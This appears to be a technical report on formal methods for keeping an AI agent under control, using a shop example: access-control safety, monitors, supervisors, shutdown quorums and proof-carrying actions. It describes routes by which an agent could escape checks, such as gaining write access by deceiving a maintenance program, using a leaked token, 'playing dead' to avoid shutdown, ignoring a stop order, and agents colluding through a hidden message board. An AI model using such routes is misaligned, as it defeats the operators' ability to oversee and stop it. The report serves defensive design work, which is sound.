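Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, defined safety for the access matrix. They describe a system by a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. If certain rights are present in certain cells of the matrix, a command carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. The system is safe for a right if no series of commands can put that right into a cell where it was not before.

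Take two commands for the shop:

- start(x, y): x creates the sub-agent y and gets the right "own" over it.
- pass(x, y): if x owns y and x may write to the database, y may write to it too.

If neither the agent nor any sub-agent has write access now, none can ever gain it without a command from the operator. The only other command that adds write access is "pass", and whoever uses it to do so must already have write access. The proof holds for any number of sub-agents. It leaves out the operator's commands because the operator can always grant access, which would make the answer trivial.

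Now add a maintenance program that may write to the database and may copy any right the agent holds. Rights seem to flow only from the agent to the program, but four permitted steps reverse the flow:

1. The agent starts a sub-agent, and gets the right to give it permissions and the right to copy its permissions.
2. The maintenance program copies from the agent the right to give the sub-agent permissions.
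3. The program gives the sub-agent write access.
4. The agent copies write access from the sub-agent.

The agent needs the program's help, which it might get by deceiving the program. If s = 0, the first step is impossible and the agent can't gain write access this way. Neither the right to create sub-agents nor the right to pass on permissions would have been enough on its own.

A system without creation has only finitely many possible matrices, so a program could in principle try them all. Creation removes this limit and lets a chain of sub-agents work as a computer's memory. Each sub-agent stands for one memory cell, its rights encode the cell's contents, and each command carries out one step of a calculation. Starting another sub-agent adds a cell. A designer can choose the commands so that a certain right appears if and only if the calculation ends. No algorithm can tell in general whether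 a calculation ends, so none can decide safety for every system with creation.

The 1976 paper also proves that safety is decidable if each command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even "start" doesn't qualify, because it both creates a sub-agent and enters a right.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the proof of this result that several textbooks had copied. The proof ignored deletions, on the grounds that commands never test for the absence of a right. But a right can't newly appear in a cell that already contains it, so the right may have to be deleted first. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete.

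Tripunitara and Li also questioned the definition of safety. If the operator withdraws the agent's read access every evening and restores it every morning, the 1976 definition counts each restoration as a leak, because it compares each matrix with the one just before. An operator would more naturally compare each matrix with the starting one, in which the agent could already read. Tripunitara and Li show that safety is undecidable under this definition too, even for one named party, one right and one object.

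A less flexible set of rules can make the question easy to answer. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, describes the *take-grant model*, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. In this model, deciding whether a system is secure takes time proportional to the system's size. The maintenance program above follows the model's rules, which let a party take rights from anyone over whom it holds "take", grant its own rights to anyone over whom it holds "grant", create new parties and give up rights.

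If everyone in the system can act, the test is a graph search. A party can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant rights, each pointing in either direction, connects it to someone who has that right. One link connects the maintenance program to the agent, so the agent can obtain write access. The test assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates, which is sensible if the agent might deceive some of them.

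### Can a monitor enforce the rule?

A company may install a monitor to prevent a rule from being broken. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Basin (2012) summarises the two requirements behind this result. The sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a run that complies.

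Schneider describes such monitors as automata. For the rule "after reading the customer list, the agent sends no email outside the company", the automaton needs two states. It begins in "unread" and moves to "read" when the agent opens the list. If the agent tries to send email outside the company while the automaton is in "read", the monitor halts the run. The monitor must detect both kinds of action and halt the run before the email leaves, so the earlier conditions about complete mediation and commit points still apply.

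Two other rules that the shop might want are beyond such a monitor:

- "The agent eventually tells the warehouse about every stock correction." This is a liveness property, so the monitor never has grounds to halt the run.
- "The agent's public posts reveal nothing about the customer list." One run can't show a violation. Someone would have to compare the posts with what the agent would have posted if the list had been different.

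For the second rule, the shop could enforce something stricter, such as no public posts after reading the list, but this would also block some harmless posts.

A ten-minute deadline turns the first rule into a safety property, but halting the agent after nine minutes doesn't inform the warehouse, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Basin's paper distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time, and gives exact conditions for enforcement in that setting. A monitor that could send the message itself would solve the shop's problem. Later researchers proved that monitors that can suppress or insert actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The shop's gate can already suppress actions, since it refuses single calls and lets the agent continue.

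### Does any supervisor exist?

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham had treated events that nobody can prevent in 1987, in a theory of control for factories and similar systems. A supervisor in their theory watches the events in a system and can disable some of them. Let L be the set of event sequences that the system could produce without supervision, and K the set that the operator permits. Every beginning of a permitted sequence must also be permitted. If the supervisor sees every event, it can restrict the system to exactly K if and only if the following holds:

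for every sequence x in K and every event u that the supervisor can't prevent, if xu is in L, then xu is in K.

In other words, no unpreventable event may lead out of the permitted behaviour.

Suppose an old settings file at the shop contains a database token. The gate can stop the agent from opening the file, but once the agent has the token, it can write directly to the database without passing through the gate. The operator permits everything except direct writes, so K contains the sequence "open file" but not that sequence followed by a direct write. The condition fails because the gate can't block that write. No supervisor can therefore allow the agent to open the file and also rule out direct writes.

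A supervisor can still enforce a stricter rule: that the agent never opens the file. Ramadge and Wonham showed that a largest enforceable part of K always exists. For a finite system, a program can find it by repeatedly removing states from which unpreventable events lead to a violation, until none remain. A model checker for ATL works in much the same way.

If the agent has the token from the start, a direct write can be the first event. The largest enforceable part of K is then empty, so no supervisor can enforce K. The shop has to change the system by revoking the token. Complete mediation excludes this case by making every write preventable.

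### Will a program stay corrigible?

These theorems restrict what an agent can do to the world, but they don't predict how it will behave. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every environment and every agent altered by an attacker, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary program P and constructs an agent that violates corrigibility if P halts and otherwise stays idle. A program that could always predict violations could therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

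Nayebi extends the result to more powerful oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and concludes that no such protocol can certify an arbitrary agent's safety for all time.

The agent in the proof may use unlimited memory. A real server has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle examine them all. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, which is too many to examine one by one in practice.

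A time limit of H steps makes the question decidable, because a checker can follow every possible run up to that limit. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomised algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is zero. The algorithm could also do this through a zero-knowledge proof, which would reveal only "safe" or "unsafe" and keep the model's weights and the users' logs private.

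The claim about speed is hard to accept as stated. An agent could choose random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if those values make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is then zero exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast randomised test for whether that probability is zero would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

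Sampling can support a weaker conclusion. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But an agent that misbehaves once in a million runs would pass this test 99.7% of the time. The test runs also have to resemble the agent's real work, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Why particular systems remain provable

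An undecidability theorem rules out a single method that correctly decides, for every system, whether it is safe. It leaves open whether someone can prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet language designers write grammars and prove them unambiguous. They use a test that only unambiguous grammars pass. Some unambiguous grammars fail it, but the designer can rewrite a grammar until it passes.

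The shop can design its permissions the same way. It could require that only one command adds write access and that this command needs the operator's signature. A short program can check the list of commands for this pattern. The program will reject some safe designs, which the shop will have to simplify.

Nayebi mentions restricting agents to a class that a checker can handle, but doubts that people would do so in practice. Nayebi's alternatives are statistical guarantees, and layers of incentives, detection and response. For rules about actions, a gate is another option, because the agent can then be any program. The proof about w from the beginning of this report also covers the agent that waits for P to halt. If P halts after a billion steps and the agent then tries to write, the gate refuses that write just as it would have refused an earlier one.

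### Does the result carry over to a similar setting?

Companies test an agent in one environment and run it in another, so a guarantee that any small change could break would be of little use. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied when an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment also won't resist it in a slightly different one. They model the environment as a set of states that the agent moves between. Some states are "safe", meaning that the agent can't leave them once it has entered, and the main example is being shut down.

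Gunter and colleagues' first theorem is about agents that come close to maximising a known reward. It applies when every agent within ε of the best possible reward in the original setting reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In any sufficiently similar setting, every agent within ε/2 of the best possible reward then does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided that it doesn't "play dead". Similarity is measured with a bisimulation metric, which compares two settings by their rewards and by where actions lead.

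An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but allows it to leave. For example, the shop's server might suspend the agent's process instead of ending it, and a scheduler might wake it with a probability of 0.001 at each step. The suspended process is almost the same as a stopped one over a single step, but it will almost certainly wake up within 10,000 steps. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change in the setting can create such a state and destroy the guarantee. An operator should therefore check that the process has ended, not just that it is inactive.

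The second theorem needs no reward and is meant for language models. It represents each state by the model's embedding of its input, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A small change in the inputs can then reduce the probability of shutdown by only a limited amount, which depends on how quickly the model's runs settle in the original setting.

Both theorems start from an agent already known to be safe, and in both, an agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may first resist for a while or improperly influence the decision to shut it down. Carey and Everitt's conditions would exclude such an agent. The first theorem also does not apply if training has given the agent a goal other than the reward in the model.

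Applying these theoretical results to a deployed agent would take measurements that are hard to get. For the first theorem, a tester would have to show that every near-optimal agent shuts down, including agents nobody has built. For the second, the tester would need a limit on how sharply the model's output can change with its input. Such a limit probably exists for any given model, but for a large model it may be too loose to rule anything out.

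### A proof with every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that each action is acceptable before the action runs, which avoids the need to predict the agent's behaviour. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, but finding one can be difficult, and no general method always succeeds.

People first write a contract, a list of precise conditions that must hold at every moment. They also provide a model of each tool, which lists the states that a call might produce. When the agent proposes a call, a program named the Airlock works out what the agent must prove. The proof must show that every outcome in the tool's model satisfies the contract, for every state consistent with what the agent can see. The agent, or a separate prover working for it, writes the proof in Lean. The Airlock runs the call only if a small checker accepts the proof.

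Suppose the shop's agent has a daily limit of 200 dollars, has spent 150, and wants to buy an advertisement for 40. The payment tool's model allows a fee of up to 5 dollars, so the agent has to prove that 150 + 40 + 5 ≤ 200, which is easy. An advertisement for 48 dollars could bring the total to 203, so no proof exists and the Airlock blocks the purchase.

The definition requires the proof to cover every state that could arise before the call runs, because the state may change while the agent prepares the proof. It also requires the tool's model to allow at least one outcome. Otherwise "every outcome satisfies the contract" would be trivially true for a call that the model doesn't cover, and the Airlock would run the call even though nobody had proved anything about it.

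Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment after it starts, for any agent and any series of requests. They have checked their proofs in Lean. This theorem requires the first four assumptions in the table. A second theorem, which extends the result from the Airlock's records to the real world, also requires the next two. Isolation allows the parties to justify the other assumptions once for every possible agent. The table's examples of failure are for the shop.

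| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | The checker has a bug |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that can arise in the records | The card company charges and reports a fee of 20 dollars |
| Start and control | The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock keeps it in one between calls | The day's contract starts with 210 dollars already spent |
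| Execution | The Airlock runs as specified | One accepted proof pays for two purchases |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | The card company charges a fee that never reaches the records |
| Adequacy | Meeting the contract gives the protection that the parties specified | The contract limits card payments, but the agent can also buy on invoice |
| Isolation | The agent affects the system only through the Airlock | The agent finds a payment password in a file |

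Even with all seven in place, the parties may have specified the wrong protection. In one of the paper's examples, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could look for such cases before anyone signs.

They leave practical evaluation to others. Nobody yet knows how often agents would find the proofs in time, or how many resources the contracts and proofs would require. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, even when the action is harmless, so a difficult contract could keep the shop safe but prevent it from processing orders.

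### From the model to the deployment

A proof can be correct even when its assumptions are false of a real deployment, and *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) treats confidence in the proof and confidence in the assumptions as separate layers. A proof can leave out substantial parts of a system. The Lean proofs in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which concerns authorisation at the moment an action commits, don't cover the cryptographic code, recovery after a crash, or whether the approval service keeps its records correctly.

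Better engineering can shorten the list. In Cedar and SoundGate, only tests connect the verified model to the program that runs. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation system that runs the verified Lean functions themselves, so its core doesn't depend on such tests to match the verified model. The system's guarantee still depends on the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data came from, the external tools and the human reviewers. The core checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but it can't check whether the reviewer was right to give it.

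In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the host program takes the facts used in a decision from the authoritative database, so a note claiming that a customer has approved a refund doesn't count as approval.

Some assumptions will remain, and *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) includes them in its theorem as probabilities. The system it describes keeps a signed record of what an agent did and checks that each action was authorised. An attacker can defeat it by forging a signature or breaking a hash function, both of which are extremely unlikely. But the bound also has terms for deployment failures, including the chance that an action with real effects never enters the record. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, stronger cryptography won't bring the bound on the overall chance of failure much below 1 in 1,000. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company that developed the system, reduce this risk by letting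 only one component hold the credentials needed to make changes. This is an administrative measure that someone has to keep checking.

All these systems leave the neural network unverified. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, and the networks behind today's agents are far larger than those exact methods can handle. Someone would also have to define deception precisely for every possible conversation before verifying that a model never deceives its operator.

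*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that dangerous systems should come with quantitative guarantees that extend well beyond permissions, as other safety-critical engineering does. The verifier could check each of a system's outputs instead of the whole system, so people wouldn't have to understand the network. AI systems could also help build the world models and find the proofs, since people would need to trust only the checker and whatever they had reviewed.

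Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. Whether an agent meets a specification such as "the agent harms no customer" depends on how people react to what they read, and nobody has a model of those reactions on which to base a proof.

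Supporters can answer that a rough model is good enough if it errs on the side of including too much. The shop doesn't have to know the exact fee on a payment, only that it never exceeds 5 dollars. This works well for w or b, where the relevant part of the world is a database or an account. When less is known, this approach restricts the agent more. If the fee could be as high as 60 dollars and the agent has 50 left to spend, it can't prove that any purchase is safe, and the guarantee holds because the agent buys nothing.

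## When several parties share control

Most of the guarantees so far deal with an operator who gives one order at a time. At the shop, the operator, the security officer and the user may all set r to 0, and the operator and security officer share control of w. A guarantee about a shared variable has to state which combinations of parties can change it. It also has to hold when the parties disagree, when one is away and when some make mistakes.

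### Four rules for sharing a setting

The four basic rules are that any one party may make the change, that all of them must agree, that a *quorum* (a fixed number, such as two of three) must agree, and that the highest-ranked party's order prevails. A company can use different rules for different variables, and even for switching the same variable on and switching it off.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggested that when a committee oversees a powerful AI system, some systems should perhaps require full consensus for a shutdown, while others should let any stakeholder order one alone. The better choice depends on the mistakes people make. Suppose three people can stop the shop's agent. When the agent needs stopping, each person fails to press stop with probability 0.1. When it doesn't, each presses stop with probability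 0.05. Their errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping | Needed stop missed | Unnecessary stop |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | 0.143 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Under the any-one rule, the shop misses a needed stop only if all three people miss it, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But a single wrong press stops the agent, so the probability of an unnecessary stop is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. With a quorum of two, a needed stop fails if at least two people miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Both kinds of error are then rarer than with one person. A ranking doesn't reduce either kind, because the person at the top decides alone and makes as many mistakes as before.

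The choice between any-one and two-of-three depends on how much a missed stop costs compared with an unnecessary one. If a stop is needed on one occasion in 100, the any-one rule is better when a missed stop costs more than about 500 times as much as an unnecessary one. If an unnecessary stop costs the shop 100 dollars in delayed orders, that threshold is about 50,000 dollars. Losing the order table would cost 100,000 dollars, so the any-one rule is better in that case.

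All these figures assume that the three people miss problems independently. Suppose instead that they rely on the same dashboard, and it hides the problem in 5% of the cases that need a stop. Each person still misses 10% of needed stops overall, but half of those misses are now shared by all three. The any-one rule then misses 5.0% of needed stops instead of 0.1%, and two-of-three misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%. The all-must-agree rule improves from 27.1% to 19.2% because the misses overlap. Even ten people watching the same dashboard couldn't bring the rate below 5%. A second source of information, such as a separate count of the rows in the order table, would help much more.

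### One party to stop, a quorum to restart

CL-PC can't express these rules directly because it gives every variable exactly one owner. In *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games* (2017), Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues dropped that restriction, letting several parties act on the same variable while a fixed rule determines its value. They proved that checking an ATL formula in such a model reduces, in polynomial time, to checking one in a model with a single owner per variable. Roughly, each party votes by setting its own copy of the variable, and an artificial extra party computes the shared value from the votes. Existing model checkers can therefore handle shared variables.

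At the shop, let each of the three people own a vote, where 1 means "the agent may run". Two of the rules become:

- any one can stop the agent: r = v₁ and v₂ and v₃;
- all must agree to stop it: r = v₁ or v₂ or v₃.

Under the first formula, each person can make r false whatever the others do. But the agent runs only while all three votes are 1, so any one person can also keep it off indefinitely. In general, if k of n votes are enough to stop the agent, it needs n − k + 1 votes to keep running.

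The shop might want any one person to be able to stop the agent and any two to be able to restart it. No formula that uses only the current votes can do this. Suppose the security officer votes 0 and the other two vote 1. These votes should stop a running agent, but they should also restart a stopped one. The gate therefore has to store whether someone has stopped the agent since the last restart.

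Different rules for stopping and restarting make sense because the shop can usually recover from an unnecessary stop, while a wrong restart may let the agent finish the damage. If each of the three people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a restart after a justified stop, and one approval is enough, a wrong restart happens in 27.1% of cases. Requiring two approvals reduces this to 2.8%, but an unnecessary stop then lasts until two people are available.

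Critch and Krueger have two further concerns about letting everyone stop a system. Stakeholders who disagree about whether the system works properly may stop it so often that it becomes useless. And if much of society depends on a system, a malicious person who gains access to its stop control can threaten to use it. Critch and Krueger would give access to such a control only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make that access revocable. They also see this risk as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

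### Guarding against abuse and absence

*Separation of duty* prevents one person from carrying out a sensitive task alone. David Clark and David Wilson brought it from commercial practice into computer security in 1987. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) defined a version for permissions, which requires that no group of fewer than k people hold all the permissions a task needs. They showed that checking this requirement is intractable in general, though it is easy for very small organizations.

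Its counterpart is *resiliency*, which Li, Tripunitara and Wang introduced in 2006. In its simplest form, it requires that if any s people are absent, the rest together still have every permission the task needs. This version is easy to check because it is met exactly when at least s + 1 people have each permission. Stronger versions, which require several separate teams of limited size, are intractable to check in general.

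The two requirements work against each other. With n interchangeable approvers and a quorum of k, a group of c dishonest people can't act alone if k is at least c + 1. The absence of s people doesn't block the task if k is at most n − s. A suitable quorum exists only if

n ≥ c + s + 1.

To tolerate one dishonest person and one absence, the shop needs three approvers and a quorum of two. To tolerate two of each, it needs five approvers and a quorum of three. The shop needs more people if employees have different permissions. Suppose one person must prepare a large refund and a different person must approve it. To keep issuing these refunds when any one person is absent, the shop needs four employees instead of three, with two who can prepare refunds and two others who can approve them.

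These definitions start from a list of who holds which permission. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the smallest groups of parties that can actually bring about a given outcome. It covers 599 outcomes in three coding agents, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials. In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, 279 outcomes needed both the agent and a reviewer, who was the user in one mode and an AI model in the other. In the "Full Access" mode, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. This mode made only two new outcomes possible, but it removed every check by a second party.

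The labels on settings were a poor guide to what the agent could do alone. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the agent's ordinary file editing, but the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes alone as in building mode, for example by running shell commands. Some approval rules in Codex and OpenCode also failed to recognise operations carried out less directly, although Codex's sandbox still blocked such operations outside the workspace.

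Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. Chen and colleagues call the addition *replication* when the new agent can do alone what an existing agent can do alone, and *separation* when both have to take part. Sub-agents in Codex inherit the main agent's permissions, so each one can use them independently. If three agents can each write to the database and each makes a harmful write with probability 0.05, the any-one row of the table applies and the chance of harm is 14.3%.

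Chen and colleagues count a reviewer as a full participant even if the reviewer approves everything. They may also have missed some ways to bring about an outcome, so it could require fewer parties than they report, but not more.

### Orders that conflict or cross

Suppose the operator tells a shop's AI agent to send no email today, and the user then asks it to announce a discount to all customers. If both orders are ordinary messages, the agent has to work out who gave each order, who has more authority, and whether the orders conflict.

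*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on problems of this kind. In one, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models and an engineer asks to continue. Nearly all the models carried out the right instructions less accurately when users conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. The chat interfaces in the tests had a single role for all users, so a speaker's identity appeared only as text in the prompt. The cases are synthetic, but the same mechanism is likely to exist in real products.

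A clear ranking of users helps only if it covers every case. *Harness-MU* (2026) formalises a ranking in which each user has a fixed level of authority and the agent must follow the core goals of the active users at the highest level. If two people share that level and want opposite things, the agent must follow contradictory goals. If the operator logs off, the formula on its own may make the user the highest-ranked person present. The shop can avoid both problems by turning the operator's order into a setting at the gate. The setting stays in force after the operator leaves, and the gate blocks the discount email even if the agent misjudges the ranking.

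When two people change settings at nearly the same time, one can accidentally undo the other's change. Suppose the operator opens the settings page while w is 1, and the security officer then sets w to 0. A minute later, the operator raises the spending limit and saves the whole page, which still contains the old value of w. This returns w to 1, although nobody decided to restore write access. Both people were entitled to make their changes, so nothing looks wrong in a log of permissions.

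One remedy is to give the settings a version number. The system accepts a change only if the settings are still at the version the person saw, so it would reject the operator's save. Another remedy is to store each person's vote separately. If w is 1 only when both votes are 1, the operator's save can't overwrite the officer's 0. This also works for b if each person sets a limit and the gate applies the smallest. The order of the changes then doesn't matter, so the shop doesn't need to keep exact time across several servers.

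### When nobody can act, or nobody does

A rule that requires several people's approval can leave a setting stuck. In a *deadlock*, each party waits for another. Suppose the security officer won't approve a restart without the operator's report on the fault, but the operator can't finish the report without data that only the running agent can retrieve. The agent stays off even though neither person has made a mistake. In a *veto*, one side blocks the change alone. If a change needs approval from k out of n people, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing or being absent.

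The shop can name deputies, let the officer approve a limited restart with w at 0, or set a time after which a default applies. But a default can undermine the quorum. If the agent restarts automatically when nobody answers for an hour, one person can get a restart by keeping the others busy. An emergency override has a similar weakness because it gives one person the power the quorum was meant to divide, so it should at least expire soon and notify everyone else.

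The opposite problem appears when everyone can act but each person expects someone else to. Critch and Krueger warn that involving more groups in governance can create this diffusion of responsibility, which can cancel the benefit of the any-one rule. If the presence of two colleagues raises each person's chance of missing a needed stop from 0.1 to 0.5, all three miss it with probability 0.125, compared with 0.1 for one person alone. Three people do worse than one whenever each person's chance of missing the stop rises above about 0.46.

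*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Diffusion of responsibility may not be the whole explanation, because two riders tried briefly to pull him free and perhaps never thought of the button. Perez also cites a study in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Bystanders often help, but a company can't rely on them to do so.

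The shop can let everyone stop the agent and assign one named person at a time to watch it. If that person doesn't respond to an alarm within a minute, the alarm can pass to the next person. The shop can run drills with fake alarms to test whether this works.

### Permissions that combine badly

Two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. Suppose the operator lets the agent email suppliers, and the security officer separately lets it read the customer list to remove duplicates. Each decision is reasonable, but the agent can now send the customer list to a supplier. Neither person approved that combination, and they may not know about each other's decisions.

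The shop could prohibit any agent from holding both permissions, which applies separation of duty to agents. But if one sub-agent reads the list and another sends the email, the first can pass the data to the second. The rule then has to cover the whole group of agents, or the gate has to track the data, as CaMeL does. Before granting a permission, the operator should consider what the agent could do by combining it with the permissions it already has.

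A related problem arises when an agent serves several people. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing data.

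The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. An agent can be in the same position. Suppose the shop's user isn't allowed to read the order table but asks the agent, which is allowed to, for a summary of yesterday's orders. The database permits the read because it checks only the agent's permission.

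Letting the agent do only what both it and the requester may do would prevent the leak, but it would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording statistics, since users had no right to write to the statistics file either. His company first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler uses that ticket to write debugging output and its own ticket to write statistics. Each ticket both names a file and proves the right to use it, so a user can't direct the compiler to a file just by knowing its name.

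Current agent software often lacks even a simpler check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks any call it cannot confirm is allowed. If hostile text causes an agent to change the account that receives a merchant's money, the call goes through as long as the new account number is well formed.

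Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a gate that compares those values with lists the operator has written and the model can't influence. It refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that was given the reasons for earlier refusals. However, the tests were small and run by the gate's own developer, and an early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number". The published procedure also checks each value separately, so it could let one customer's refund go to another customer's verified account unless the policy links accounts to customers. To solve Hardy's problem fully, the gate must take into account whom the agent is acting for.

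In *collusion*, parties deliberately combine their permissions. A quorum of two protects against one dishonest person, but not against two who cooperate or one who has two accounts. If the reviewers are AIs, two copies of the same model may approve the same bad action without communicating, and the approval log would look the same as if they had colluded.

Agents can also cooperate when their designers expected them to be isolated. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident were meant to have no contact, but found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Approvals from several such agents should count as one unless there is good evidence that the agents are independent. The shop would do better to require approvals from parties with different interests and different information, and to keep at least one human in every quorum.

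### Orders from someone who only appears entitled

Every rule for sharing control depends on the system correctly identifying who is giving the order. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran agents with email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines for two weeks, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the researcher and the agent had already been in contact, the agent detected that the underlying account was different and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier contact and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and to reassign administrative access.

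The agent therefore had enough information to detect the impostor, but its check depended on the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent account number, which works within one chat service but not across several. A stronger remedy is to make the gate require a cryptographic signature or a second proof of identity before any change to a control variable.

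An outsider can also cause an unwanted stop. In another case, a researcher with a genuine complaint about privacy pressed an agent for larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. The owner reversed this with one message. The any-one rule should therefore apply only to entitled parties. The shop may still want to require weaker proof of identity for a stop than for a restart, since someone who notices an emergency may not have a security key at hand.

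### Supervisors who each see part of the system

A company may use several gates, or supervisors, each of which observes only some of the events. In 1992, Karen Rudie and Murray Wonham worked out when such supervisors can enforce a rule together. Each supervisor can block certain events without the others' agreement. Together they can restrict the system to exactly K, the set of permitted event sequences, if and only if K meets two conditions. The first is the earlier condition for a single supervisor, about unpreventable events. The second, which Rudie and Wonham call *co-observability*, is that whenever a preventable event would lead out of K, at least one supervisor that can block it must be able to determine this from its own observations.

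Suppose a finance gate receives the total the agent has refunded today, a security gate receives fraud alerts, and either can block a refund. If the rule forbids refunds when the total is too high or there is an alert, each gate can block the cases it detects, so the condition holds. If the rule forbids refunds only when both are true, the condition fails, because each gate can check only one of the two. Neither can block a forbidden refund without sometimes blocking a permitted one.

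The second rule becomes enforceable if a refund is blocked only when both gates vote to block it. The finance gate votes to block when the total is high, and the security gate votes to block when there is an alert. Yoo and Lafortune studied such alternatives in 2002. The sharing rule therefore affects which policies separate gates can enforce and how often they make mistakes. The gates could also share their observations, but then the guarantee would depend on the connection between them.

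For a finite system and a fixed number of supervisors, a program can check co-observability in polynomial time. But the operator may only want the supervisors to keep behavior somewhere within K while always leaving the agent able to finish its work. Thistle proved in 2005 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such supervisors exist, and Tripakis had found related undecidable problems a year earlier. The difficulty has a similar source to the one in ATL when two allies each see something the other doesn't. The shop can avoid the general problem by writing a specific rule for each gate and checking the combination, instead of having a program search for the rules.

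### An agent that serves several people's interests

In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to defer because a press of the switch shows that stopping is better for the one human it serves. With several humans, this reasoning can fail. To extend the game to two people, suppose continuing is worth −3 to the operator and +5 to the user, and the agent maximises the sum. If the operator orders a stop, the agent learns that stopping is better for the operator. But continuing still has a total value of +2, so the agent has a reason to ignore the order. An agent that serves everyone's interests therefore won't necessarily let any one of them stop it.

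*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that serve the interests of several people, called principals. The agent has to infer its principals' preferences from their behaviour, which gives them a reason to mislead it. If the user in the example gains only 1 from continuing, the total is −2 and the agent should stop, but the user can keep it running by acting as if the gain were 5. In one of the paper's games, people first choose among options for themselves and the agent then acts for the group. Anyone who pretends to like a bad option has to choose it for themselves, which reduces the incentive to mislead.

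A theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite from the 1970s shows how general the problem is. If a deterministic voting rule can produce at least three outcomes, either one voter decides everything or some voter can sometimes gain by misstating a preference. The theorem does not apply to a two-valued variable like r. If each person cares only about whether the agent is on or off, an honest vote under any quorum is always at least as good for that person as a false one.

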